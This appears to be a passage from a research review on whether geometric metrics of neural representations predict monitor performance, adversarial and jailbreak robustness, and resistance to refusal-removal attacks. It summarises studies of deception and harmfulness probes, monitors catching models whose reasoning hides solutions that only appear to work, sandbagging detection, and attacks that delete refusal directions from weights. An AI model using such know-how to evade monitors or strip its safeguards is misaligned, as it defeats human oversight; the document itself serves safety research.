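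*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports the same difference between old and new probes for safety-relevant behaviour. In some training runs, frozen probes came to score responses as harmless even though the models still complied with harmful requests, while newly fitted probes could still detect harmfulness. In the study's selected models, whose probes were updated throughout training, new linear probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as in the original models. Fel and colleagues likewise found that refitted linear probes recovered the concept in most settings.

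Some of this fragility may come from how developers build probes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input relative to a set of anchors instead of by its raw coordinates. A description based on cosines to fixed anchor inputs would not change under rotation, since rotation preserves cosines. Probes trained this way were more robust to model updates than standard probes. When transferred to a different model, they kept on average at least 85% of their advantage over chance. At 85%, an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to 0.84. Transfer sometimes failed even though the property remained easy to decode in the new model.

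### Stability with and without labels

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare a label-free score with a label-informed version of the same idea. The label-free score, called Shesha, randomly splits the coordinates of a representation into two halves, calculates the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each half, and takes the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances. A high value means that pairs of inputs that are close together in one half tend to be close together in the other. The label-informed version correlates the distances with whether the two inputs in each pair have different labels.

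Raju tested whether these scores predict steerability in models that turn sentences into vectors. For each model, Raju trained a probe, shifted the vectors along the probe's weights, and recorded the largest drop in the probe's accuracy. The table gives Spearman correlations between each score and that drop, for 69 models on synthetic sentences and 35 models on two real datasets, SST-2 (sentiment) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another).

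| Score | Needs labels | Synthetic | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-informed Shesha | Yes | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Fisher discriminant (class separation) | Yes | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Label-free Shesha | No | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Anisotropy | No | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

(For MNLI, the main text gives 0.35 for label-free Shesha instead of 0.22. Neither figure is statistically significant.)

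On the two sentiment tasks, "steerability" partly measures how well a refitted probe reads the property, which makes it closer to monitorability than its name suggests. Shifting every vector along the probe's weights adds the same amount to every score, so after a large enough shift the probe gives every input the same answer. With two equally common classes, accuracy then falls to 50%. A probe that starts at 90% can lose about 40 points, and one that starts at 60% can lose about 10. Label-informed Shesha still had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability on SST-2 after Raju controlled for two measures of class separation, but Raju did not control for the probe's initial accuracy.

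On this reading, label-free stability predicted readability only for the synthetic sentences, which were designed to vary mainly in sentiment. Anisotropy did somewhat better on real data, and more anisotropic models were easier to steer, contrary to the usual preference for isotropy. However, most of the easiest models to steer had been trained on labelled sentence pairs, so the training method could explain both their anisotropy and their steerability.

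One result complicates Raju's conclusion that predicting steerability requires a label-informed score. A score based on Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best matches two sets of points, correlated with steerability at 0.98 on SST-2 and 0.89 on MNLI. Raju does not say whether this score used labels. If it did not, a label-free score did about as well as the label-informed one.

#### Detecting drift

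Raju reaches the opposite conclusion for drift and recommends the label-free approach. However, the drift score compares all the pairwise distances before and after a change, instead of comparing two halves of one representation. Between 23 base models and their instruction-tuned versions, this score averaged 25%, compared with 13% for CKA. The two measures have different scales, so the larger number does not show greater sensitivity.

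A fairer test added increasing amounts of noise to 26 sentence models and measured the accuracy of refitted sentiment classifiers. The loss of accuracy correlated at 0.93 with Shesha and at 0.94 with both CKA and Procrustes distance. More noise raises all these quantities, so high correlations were almost guaranteed. When accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point, Shesha and CKA each gave a false alarm in 7% of cases, and Procrustes distance in 44%.

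These results support using label-free comparisons to detect that a representation has changed, but they provide little evidence about whether a frozen monitor still works. The drift score depends only on cosine distances, so it stays at exactly zero under a rotation that breaks the monitor.

### Direct tests of the spectrum

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) directly tests whether a spectral metric can predict how hard a property is to read. Its label-free index uses the concentration of variance in the leading direction, on the theory that a strong signal will stand out there. In real language models, the index's correlation with probing difficulty was only 0.09. Within groups of tasks with the same value of a mixing parameter called purity, the correlation ranged from −0.34 to 0.36. A measure of class separation that uses labels reached 0.85 in one such group and 0.76 in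 another. The paper attributes the index's failure to dominant directions that are unrelated to bias. Massive activations and rogue dimensions cause the same problem for effective rank and cosine.

In the same paper, feeding the index into a mathematical model of how purity affects the signal raised the correlation to 0.88. But this figure pools groups with different purity, so some of the correlation may come from the purity values rather than the spectrum.

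Variance was no better at identifying directions that generalise. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the easiest but only 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the new datasets, using the same 100 principal components, scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so those components contained the information needed to detect deception in these datasets.

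Yoo and Skapars then used labelled target examples to select 8 to 15 components and retrained the probe on role-playing data. AUROC rose by 0.22 and 0.23 on the two harder datasets. Taking the same number of highest-variance components did far worse. The model did not change in this experiment, so its spectrum on any fixed set of prompts was constant, yet the same probe could be good or nearly useless depending on the data. Asking a language model to describe each component and pick the ones likely to generalise closed 78% of the gap for insider trading and 25% for underperformance, without labels from those datasets.

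Teo and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of dimension directly. They projected representations onto fewer dimensions or added a narrow layer, and linear probes then distinguished harmful from benign prompts less accurately in Llama2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. This is some evidence that lowering dimension can make monitoring worse. It doesn't show that effective rank predicts the drop in accuracy, since both changes also discard particular directions, and the paper compares a few altered models instead of ranking many models by a metric. Teo and colleagues regard the drop as part of their defence against jailbreaks, but it could be a drawback for a developer who relies on a harmfulness probe.

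Wang evaluated spectral alarms against held-out loss rather than monitor performance. No published study appears to have computed effective rank, intrinsic dimension, anisotropy and Fisher information on a series of model updates and compared them with the AUROC of frozen and refitted safety probes. Duan's updated models would be a good place to start because the probe results already exist.

### Written reasoning

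Monitoring written reasoning requires different measurements, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* uses several. In one, a language model rates the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer) and for legibility. The score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a coverage of 4 and a legibility of 1 give a score of 2. After training that rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning, this score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions.

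Such ratings show whether reasoning looks complete, but not whether a monitor can use it. A more direct method is to count how many solutions known to be bad a monitor catches. On programming tasks, hidden tests revealed which solutions only appeared to work. For a model whose reasoning concealed this, a monitor caught 1.4% of the bad solutions and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the others. After the model was post-trained to make its reasoning more informative, the monitor caught 37% and wrongly flagged 3.9%. Without one of the training constraints, the catch rate rose to 55% but the false-alarm rate rose to 20%, so neither rate is enough on its own to judge monitorability.

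A third measurement is how well a monitor can predict, from part of the reasoning, whether the eventual response will be safe. The table gives the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses) in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter model before and after the same kind of post-training.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | Qwen3.5-35B, reading the text | Linear probe on activations |
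|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5 to 70.2 | 63.8 to 74.6 | 71.4 to 80.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1 to 67.4 | 68.1 to 73.4 | 74.1 to 77.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3 to 66.1 | 64.5 to 69.8 | 68.5 to 73.6 |

Text monitors and the probe improved by similar amounts, so the two kinds of monitorability increased together on these benchmarks. Unsafe responses also became less common on two of the three benchmarks. Balanced accuracy corrects for that change, but the remaining unsafe responses may have been easier to classify.

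The training reward in this study is a label-free, non-geometric estimate of how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. Suppose the model writes four chains of reasoning for one prompt, and a certain output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or 1.07, before dividing by the length of the output. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero. Monitoring improved when training raised this quantity, which is better evidence than a correlation. The reward is also much more closely related to monitorability than a spectrum is, because it measures how the model's reasoning relates to its output.

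No study appears to link effective rank, intrinsic dimension, anisotropy or Fisher information to the monitorability of written reasoning. A high effective rank at some layer could accompany clear, incomplete or misleading reasoning, and there is no evidence about which is more likely.

### The price of a small labelled test

For many probes, a label-free metric saves little effort because labelling the data takes little work. Duan used at most 1,000 labelled prompts per property, about 300 of them for testing. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used 750 examples per class to fit its harmfulness probes and 250 per class to test them. At a minute per prompt, one person could label 300 prompts in five hours.

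A standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives the precision of such a test. The table shows the half-width of a 95% confidence interval.

| Test examples per class | True AUROC 0.85 | True AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 150 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 250 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Even 100 prompts would usually reveal the worst failures in Duan's repair test, where probes for personal information lost 0.13 to 0.15. Testing both versions of the model on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise than the table indicates, because chance variation in the prompts affects both. The labelled test may need less computation than a spectral metric, since estimating the effective rank of a layer with 4,096 dimensions can take many thousands of inputs.

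Labels for prompts can also be reused, because a harmful request remains harmful after the model changes. For deception or cheating, somebody has to judge new responses from each new model, so label-free methods could save the most work there. Refitting a probe takes more labels than testing one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits trends on small models to predict how well a probe will work on a larger one, and whether more labels or a larger model is the cheaper way to reach a given error rate. Realignment needs no labels, but the developer must have kept the old model or its activations, and an unregularised affine map in 4,096 dimensions needs at least 4,097 pairs of activations.

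Small tests are weakest at the low false-alarm rates that a deployed monitor needs. With 150 benign prompts, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.7%. But benign prompts are usually easy to collect, so a developer can include many more of them. If none of 300 benign prompts sets off the monitor, its false-alarm rate on similar prompts is probably below 1%.

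## Whether the metrics predict robustness

A probe can keep working on a model that has become easier to attack, so evidence about monitoring does not show whether a metric predicts robustness. Whether it does also depends on the type of disturbance. Some studies link rank to loss after quantization, or Fisher information to lost refusals after fine-tuning, but these results do not cover altered photographs, jailbreak prompts, or attackers who have the weights and delete the features that produce refusals.

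### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is an ordinary image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attack can alter each one within a fixed limit.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that robust accuracy falls as dimension rises, but they measured the dimension of inputs, not activations. For each class, they generated images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, then estimated the dimension of this set with the participation ratio and TwoNN, which requires no labelled images. Each CIFAR-10 image they studied consists of 3,072 numbers, and real photographs of one class have a participation ratio of about 10. The confident images had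 a participation ratio of about 3,060 for a standard network with a robust accuracy of zero, and about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks they studied.

Their explanation is that a high-dimensional set fills so much of the image space that every image lies close to it. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a mean square of 1/6, so the expected squared distance from a random image to an unbounded flat region is (D − d)/6, where D is the dimension of the image space and d is the dimension of the region. With D = 3,072, this is 512 for a single point and 2 for d = 3,060. For regions of limited size, Salvatore and colleagues put the distance at about 500 for low dimensions and 50 for full dimension. But the attacks they used to measure robust accuracy can move an image by a squared distance of at most 3, so the toy model alone doesn't explain why those attacks succeed. In real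 networks with high-dimensional sets, the measured distance did fall towards zero.

The 18 networks come from a public leaderboard and differ in training method, size and training data. Salvatore and colleagues do not appear to control for these differences. The confidence threshold is another possible confounder. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about ordinary test images, while robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident when they are right. A 90% threshold therefore selects fairly typical images for a standard network but extreme ones for a robust network, which could by itself make the robust network's set smaller.

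In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) found the same sign for a property of the weights called effective dimensionality. They computed it as Σ λ/(λ + z), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss and z is a constant. With z = 1, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 give 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01, or 1.5. Computing effective dimensionality requires labels because computing the loss does.

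In three architectures, adversarial training (training on images altered to cause errors) lowered the effective dimensionality. With outliers removed, a linear fit on dimensionality explained at least 73% of the variation in accuracy under attack relative to accuracy on clean images. The training method can explain a trend within one architecture, where size is fixed, because it may change dimensionality and robustness separately. Among ordinarily trained networks, size is also a confounder, because larger networks in most families had lower dimensionality and were often slightly more robust. Khachaturov and Mullins say their findings do not establish causation.

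### Experiments that change the geometry

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) kept the architecture, size and data fixed. They added a term to the training loss to raise or lower class selectivity, the degree to which each unit responds to one class more than to the others. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 for each setting. Reducing selectivity raised accuracy on naturally corrupted images, such as blurred ones, from 13.5% to 17%, but made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial images.

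An earlier version of the work, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), reports that networks with low selectivity had higher-dimensional activations in their early layers. Higher dimension was thus associated with more robustness to one disturbance and less to another. The added term changes more than dimension, so dimension may not be the cause. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes a similar split for effective rank. It cites earlier work that associates low effective rank with adversarial robustness, while its own experiments associate high effective rank with robustness to injected noise.

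The most direct test is to set the spectrum. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) forced networks to have a 1/n spectrum like that of the visual cortex. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) searched over spectra proportional to n^(−α). With 1,000 directions, the effective rank is 180 at α = 1, 5.1 at α = 2 and 2.0 at α = 3, so this search covers a wide range of effective ranks.

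In fully connected networks, exponents of about 2 to 3 gave better accuracy and adversarial robustness than 1, the brain-like value that α-ReQ also favours. In convolutional networks, lower exponents gave the best accuracy on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They also gave the best robustness on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 higher exponents were best for robustness.

Low dimension is associated with adversarial robustness in most of these studies. The digit networks are an exception, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* links low effective dimension to vulnerability. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) attributes the weak robustness of ordinary end-to-end training to a slowly decaying spectrum, but it compares two training methods, so the difference in robustness could come from the method rather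 than the spectrum.

### Removing refusals from inside a model

An attacker who has a model's weights can try to suppress its refusals by deleting the direction that separates its activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. Labunets asked whether OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct resists this attack better when its refusals begin in more varied ways. Labunets used the stable rank of a matrix M as the geometric measure. M contains each harmful prompt's activation minus the average activation for harmless prompts.

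Stable rank suits this attack unusually well. The attack deletes the direction of M's mean, which should be close to M's leading direction because M is not centred. Deleting the leading direction removes exactly 1/(stable rank) of the total squared length of M's rows, which is all of it at a stable rank of 1, half at 2 and a third at 3. Labunets's values were mostly between 1 and 3.

The match fails for attacks that delete more than one direction. Suppose one matrix has squared singular values of 4 and 4, and another has one value of 4 and forty of 0.1. Both have a stable rank of 2, but deleting the top two directions leaves nothing of the first matrix and 49% of the second's total squared singular values. Labunets did not test such attacks.

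#### Varied refusal openings

The theory concerns the first token of each refusal. Training refusals that all begin with the same token push the model's last layer in similar directions. Labunets proves that the stable rank of the matrix of first-token targets is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", and 16 if the refusals are split equally among sixteen first tokens.

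The first experiment on resistance involved no training. Labunets chose nine sets of 80 harmful prompts that the model already refused. The dataset paired these prompts with refusals, which had between 1 and 16 different first tokens in each set. Sets with more first tokens had a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers, and the attack increased harmful answers less on those sets. The effect on refusals was slight. However, the prompts also differed between sets, and Labunets tested the attack on the same prompts used to compute its direction. One average direction may fit a more varied set less well. The first tokens of the model's own refusals also varied much less than those in the dataset.

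In the second experiment, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, and compared the resulting models when each first refused at least 60% of the time. Models trained with more openings again had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals. Over all of training, the attack reduced the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16. If these rates refer to the 40 training questions, the losses are 22 and 15 refusals, a difference that could be due to chance.

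Neither experiment separates the effect of stable rank from that of the varied openings that raised it. Varied openings could make refusals harder to delete in another way, such as by teaching the model several partly independent routes to a refusal, with the higher stable rank as a by-product. A comparison of OLMo checkpoints also counts against rank as the full explanation, because the attack was much less effective after supervised fine-tuning than after the later training stages, even though the checkpoints' stable ranks largely overlapped. Labunets acknowledges that stable rank does not measure how strongly a direction controls refusal. The results are better evidence that varied openings are a partial defence than that stable rank measures resistance.

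### The same rank with different resistance

Nakamura studied larger models and counted the components that account for 95% of the change that safety training makes to activations. Mismatched chat templates inflated this count by a factor of 3.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.0 for Gemma-2-9B. Errors of this size matter because the differences of interest are no larger. With matched formatting, the counts for ordinary contrasts, such as English against French, were only about two to three times the count for safety in Llama and Gemma. Low rank is therefore common for concepts that a model represents linearly and is not a specific sign of fragile safety training.

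Nakamura then deleted the leading directions of the safety change in a band of middle layers and counted refusals of 100 harmful prompts.

| Model | Components holding 95% | Refusals before | Refusals after deleting three directions | Fewest directions tested that cut refusals below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 97% | 80% | 50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 96% | 54% | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 99% | 0% | 1 |

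Gemma had the highest count but was the easiest model to break, while Llama had the lowest and was the hardest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a higher count meant more resistance. Three models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, since a random ordering would be exactly reversed one time in six, but they do show how unreliable the count can be for comparing models.

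Ranking the directions by variance also poorly predicted their effects. In Llama, deleting the first direction alone lowered refusals to 84%, but deleting the second alone left them at 99%. Deleting the top five left more refusals (92%) than deleting the top three. The direction with the most variance had an average cosine of only 0.34 with the usual refusal direction. After Nakamura subtracted the average change on harmless prompts, the cosine rose to 0.77.

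Nakamura ran a more controlled test on a toy network, which learned a yes-or-no task and a safety rule to answer no to every input in a certain region. Compliance is how often the network followed that rule. In some runs, Nakamura added a penalty that raised the rank of the change that safety training made to the last layer's 128 activations. The rank ratio is the number of components holding 95% of that change, divided by 128.

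| Penalty strength | Rank ratio | Compliance before | After deleting 40 directions | After deleting 80 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The rank ratio alone does not predict how well compliance survives in these networks, although the first three rows seem to support rank because compliance survived much better once the ratio had risen. At a ratio of 0.40, compliance after deleting 40 directions was either 1.00 or 0.10, depending on the strength of the penalty.

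The perfect scores also call for some caution, because they are higher than the scores before the deletion. A network so badly damaged that it answers no to everything would comply perfectly with a rule that always requires no. Testing the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs after the deletion would show whether this happened.

### Jailbreak success depends on the setting

Jailbreak robustness is harder to predict because it can change with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models and jailbreak prompts while changing only the system prompt, using descriptions of ordinary personality traits unrelated to safety. One attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's against Llama-3.1-8B fell from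 54% to as low as 2%. In 18 of the 21 model-attack combinations, at least one of the five personalities made the attack more successful.

The effect also depended on the attack. Describing Llama-2-7B as conscientious raised the success rate of one attack by 56 percentage points, another by 4 and a third not at all. An effective rank computed once per model, on a fixed set of prompts, is the same in all these cases, so it can't predict the differences between them. It could be recomputed for each system prompt, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would then predict an attack's success. Park and colleagues report that the position of a model's activations along a refusal-related direction strongly predicts whether a jailbreak succeeds.

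Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that the damage from later fine-tuning can also depend on the attack. They compared direct preference optimisation with flow-based steering, which adjusts activations while the model generates text, and then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions. Under one attack, the average success rate rose by 41 percentage points for preference optimisation and 29 for steering. Under another, it rose by 13 and 16 points. Preference optimisation remained safer under both attacks, but it lost more protection than steering under the first and less under the second, so no single score from before the fine-tuning could correctly predict which method would lose more in both cases. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks even when trained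 the same way.

### Predictors that use labels or behaviour

In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a Refusal Alignment Score for comparing versions of one model. At each layer of an official safety-trained release, they find the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. They then run unsafe and jailbreak prompts through a new version and average the cosines between its activations and these directions. They convert how far this average falls below the official release's into a score from 0 to 100, which they calibrate on other versions whose rates of harmful compliance they have measured.

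On 18 held-out versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, RAS had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with measured refusal of harmful requests and ordered 83% of pairs correctly. But the test used direct requests without jailbreaks, so the result is not evidence that RAS predicts jailbreak success.

The ranking within a family is also uncertain because each model has only six versions. For Gemma, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was 0.99, but the Spearman rank correlation was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0 to 1. This suggests that RAS separates clearly safe versions from clearly unsafe ones but orders similar versions less well.

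Because RAS is relative, every official release scores 97.7 regardless of its behaviour, including Gemma's, which complied with 23% of the harmful requests. One uncensored Llama version in the calibration set still aligned positively with the refusal directions, although it complied with 94% of the requests. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution about internal signals, reporting that harmfulness scores rank successful jailbreaks in the wrong order.

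Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict jailbreak success on a new model using only its written responses and data from other models. They give many models the same prompts, convert the responses to vectors with a separate text model, and place models with similar average responses close together on a map. They then predict the new model's vulnerability from its position on the map and the measured jailbreak success rates of the other models.

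The test covered 79 models from many developers. With 50 prompts per model, the map identified the most vulnerable quarter with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.87, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Combining the map with the share of those 50 prompts that succeeded against the new model raised this to 0.94. That share had 84% of the weight in the combination, so with 50 prompts, most of the combination's accuracy came from trying the attacks on the new model.

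The map is most useful when a developer can test very few prompts. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, an estimate from five prompts has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for 50 prompts. With five prompts, combining the map, the direct count and a standard test-scoring model that allows for each prompt's difficulty gave an average error of 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 points for the test-scoring model alone. With ten or more prompts, the test-scoring model alone did better than the map alone. Harmless prompts worked about as well for building the map as a typical category of harmful ones, but the method still depends on measured success rates for other models.

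These results do not show whether RAS or the map is better, because the two studies use different models, outcomes and measures of accuracy. Guan and colleagues used probes trained on labels for a different purpose, to detect harmful responses. The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.98, compared with 0.996 for the best text monitor. Blocking the responses that a probe flagged reduced average jailbreak success against a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model from 50% to 4%. This makes the combined system safer, but it does not predict which models are vulnerable to jailbreaks without the probe.

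#### Where label-free metrics have faced these alternatives

In Viswanathan and colleagues' comparison, entropy usually detected malicious prompts better than intrinsic dimension did. No published study appears to have compared effective rank, intrinsic dimension, anisotropy or Fisher information with RAS or behavioural geometry as predictors of which model will resist jailbreaks.

Huang and colleagues' 18 versions would suit such a test, because their weights are available and their compliance with direct requests is already known. Someone would still have to measure jailbreak success and collect more activations, because RAS's 33 prompts can give at most 32 nonzero eigenvalues after centring. Ordinary unlabelled text could supply the additional activations. Many of Helm and colleagues' 79 models are available only through an interface that returns text, so only the companies that run them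 can compute activation metrics for them.

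## What happens when a model is trained to score well

A developer who learns that better models tend to have higher scores may want to add the score to the training loss. Cronbach and Meehl would have called this coaching and asked whether it improves the model or only its score. Even a strong correlation across models isn't enough to tell, because nobody manipulated the score in those models.

The score and the outcome may share a cause. For example, too high a learning rate can permanently switch off many of a network's units, which lowers the rank of its representations and harms its performance. Raising the rank in some other way would not necessarily repair the damage. The outcome may also affect the score. An agent that starts to fail at a game may see less varied situations, which could make its representations less varied too. Finally, an optimiser will improve the score in whatever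 way is easiest, such as by whitening the representations or adding noise, and good models may have reached their scores differently.

### A thousand useless dimensions

Take a centred representation with a variance of 0.09 in each of ten uncorrelated directions, so its effective rank is 10. Now append 1,000 coordinates of independent noise, each with a variance of 0.0001. The noise holds a tenth of the total variance. In general, if m equal noise directions hold a share s of the variance and the original effective rank is R, the new effective rank is

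exp(−s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)) × R^(1−s) × m^s.

Here that is 1.38 × 7.94 × 2.00, or about 22.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 10 | 22 |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 12.3 |
| Stable rank | 10 | 11.1 |
| RankMe | 10 | 593 |

The noise is independent of the original representation and of every label, so adding it to the representation does not change the conditional probability of any label. The best possible probe therefore ignores the new coordinates, but a probe fitted to limited data may do worse because it will find chance patterns in them. RankMe is by far the easiest of these measures to inflate because it is sensitive to weak directions.

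Something similar may happen unintentionally. *PRIME* (2026) trains networks to control drones that provide emergency communications. In one setting, the baseline method had a higher effective rank than the new method (about 9 to 10, compared with 7), even though more of its neurons eventually became dormant (40% to 45%, compared with 10% to 18%). The paper suggests that noisy activations from dormant neurons inflated the baseline's rank without improving its decisions.

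### Preventing collapse in image encoders

The best evidence that training on geometry can help comes from self-supervised learning. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, start with two altered versions of each image and write Z and Z′ for the two batches of embeddings. Their loss is

25 s(Z, Z′) + 25 [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + c(Z) + c(Z′).

The invariance term s is the mean squared distance between the two embeddings of the same image. The variance term v averages max(0, 1 − standard deviation) over the coordinates, so it stops pushing once every standard deviation reaches 1. The covariance term c adds up the squared covariances between different coordinates and divides by the number of coordinates. (Using the standard deviation in v matters. The gradient of the variance vanishes as the embeddings become identical, so a penalty on the variance would be weakest when the network most needed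 it.)

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, instead compute a matrix C of correlations between the coordinates of one version's embedding and those of the other's. They minimise

Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + 0.005 Σ Cᵢⱼ²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different coordinates. With both terms, a linear probe reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet. It reached 57.3% without the decorrelation term. With decorrelation alone it reached 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Decorrelation was therefore worth 14 points to a network that was also learning to match the two versions of an image, and worth nothing by itself.

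Bardes and colleagues also added their variance and covariance terms to BYOL and SimSiam, two methods that avoid collapse by other means. Both train one branch of the network to predict the other branch's output, which they treat as a fixed target. The table gives ImageNet probe accuracy in percent after 100 epochs.

| Network | Neither term | Variance term | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Collapse | 57.5 | 68.6 |
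| SimSiam without predictor or batch normalisation | Collapse | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| SimSiam without batch normalisation | 35.1 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| SimSiam, original | 67.9 | 68.1 | 67.6 |
| BYOL, original | 69.3 | 70.2 | 69.5 |

The terms rescued networks that had collapsed or were training badly, but they changed the accuracy of healthy ones by less than a point in either direction. Even BYOL's 0.9-point gain may be a partial rescue, because Bardes and colleagues suspect that its safeguards allow a very slow collapse. A developer whose model is already healthy should expect changes similar to those in the last two rows of the table.

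#### Raising local dimension

Huang, Campello and colleagues (2024), in *LDReg*, tested a loss that directly rewards a higher local intrinsic dimension. For each image in a batch, they find the 64 nearest representations. If w is the distance to the farthest of these neighbours and m is the average distance to all 64, the estimated dimension is m/(w − m). With w = 1, an average distance of 0.95 gives 19 dimensions and 0.96 gives 24. The new loss is

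original loss − β × (average of the log dimensions),

where β sets the strength of the reward. Because of the logarithm, going from 2 to 4 dimensions earns as much as going from 20 to 40.

| Method and network | Probe accuracy (%) | Effective rank | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 64.3 to 64.8 | 470 to 530 | 18.8 to 20.0 |
| SimCLR with tuned settings, ResNet-50 | 67.2 to 67.5 | 526 to 562 | 24.9 to 26.1 |
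| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 67.6 to 68.5 | 584 to 594 | 15.9 to 22.3 |
| SimCLR, ViT-B | 72.9 to 73.0 | 284 to 326 | 13.3 to 13.7 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 57.0 to 57.6 | 86 to 154 | 25.8 to 29.8 |

All five gains are small, and they aren't proportional to the rises in effective rank. MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, gained 0.6 points when its effective rank rose by 78%, while BYOL gained 0.9 points with a rise of 2%. SimCLR with LDReg had about the same effective rank as the tuned SimCLR without it, but was 2.4 points less accurate. On other datasets, LDReg had mixed effects on SimCLR after 100 epochs. For example, it lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 71.2% to 70.6%. After 1,000 epochs, it improved accuracy on all seven datasets, including by 6.3 points on car models, so the benefit may take time to appear.

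These results also show that a correlation can be a poor guide to training. Ansuini et al. and Mordacq et al. both found that models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate. A developer relying on that correlation would have tried to lower dimension, but LDReg raised local dimension and accuracy rose slightly. The studies don't strictly conflict, because they estimate dimension in different ways and on different samples.

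### Feature rank in reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested this question longest in reinforcement learning. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It learns partly from its own earlier estimates, a practice called bootstrapping, so its training targets keep changing. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured the rank of the last hidden layer by counting how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 99% of the sum of all of them. They call this count effective rank, and *Plasticine* (2025) calls it stable rank, but both names usually refer to other quantities, so "feature rank" is a safer term.

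In agents trained on recorded Atari games, feature rank eventually fell to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512, and scores generally fell with it. Extra training steps on the same data made both declines worse. The rank did not collapse when Kumar and colleagues replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns.

Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, 0.001 × (σ_max² − σ_min²), where the σ are singular values of the features. With recorded data, the penalty improved DQN, a standard agent, on all 16 games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an agent designed for recorded data, on 11 games, with a median gain of 14.1%. Among agents that collected their own data, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues concede that the penalty "only addresses a symptom".

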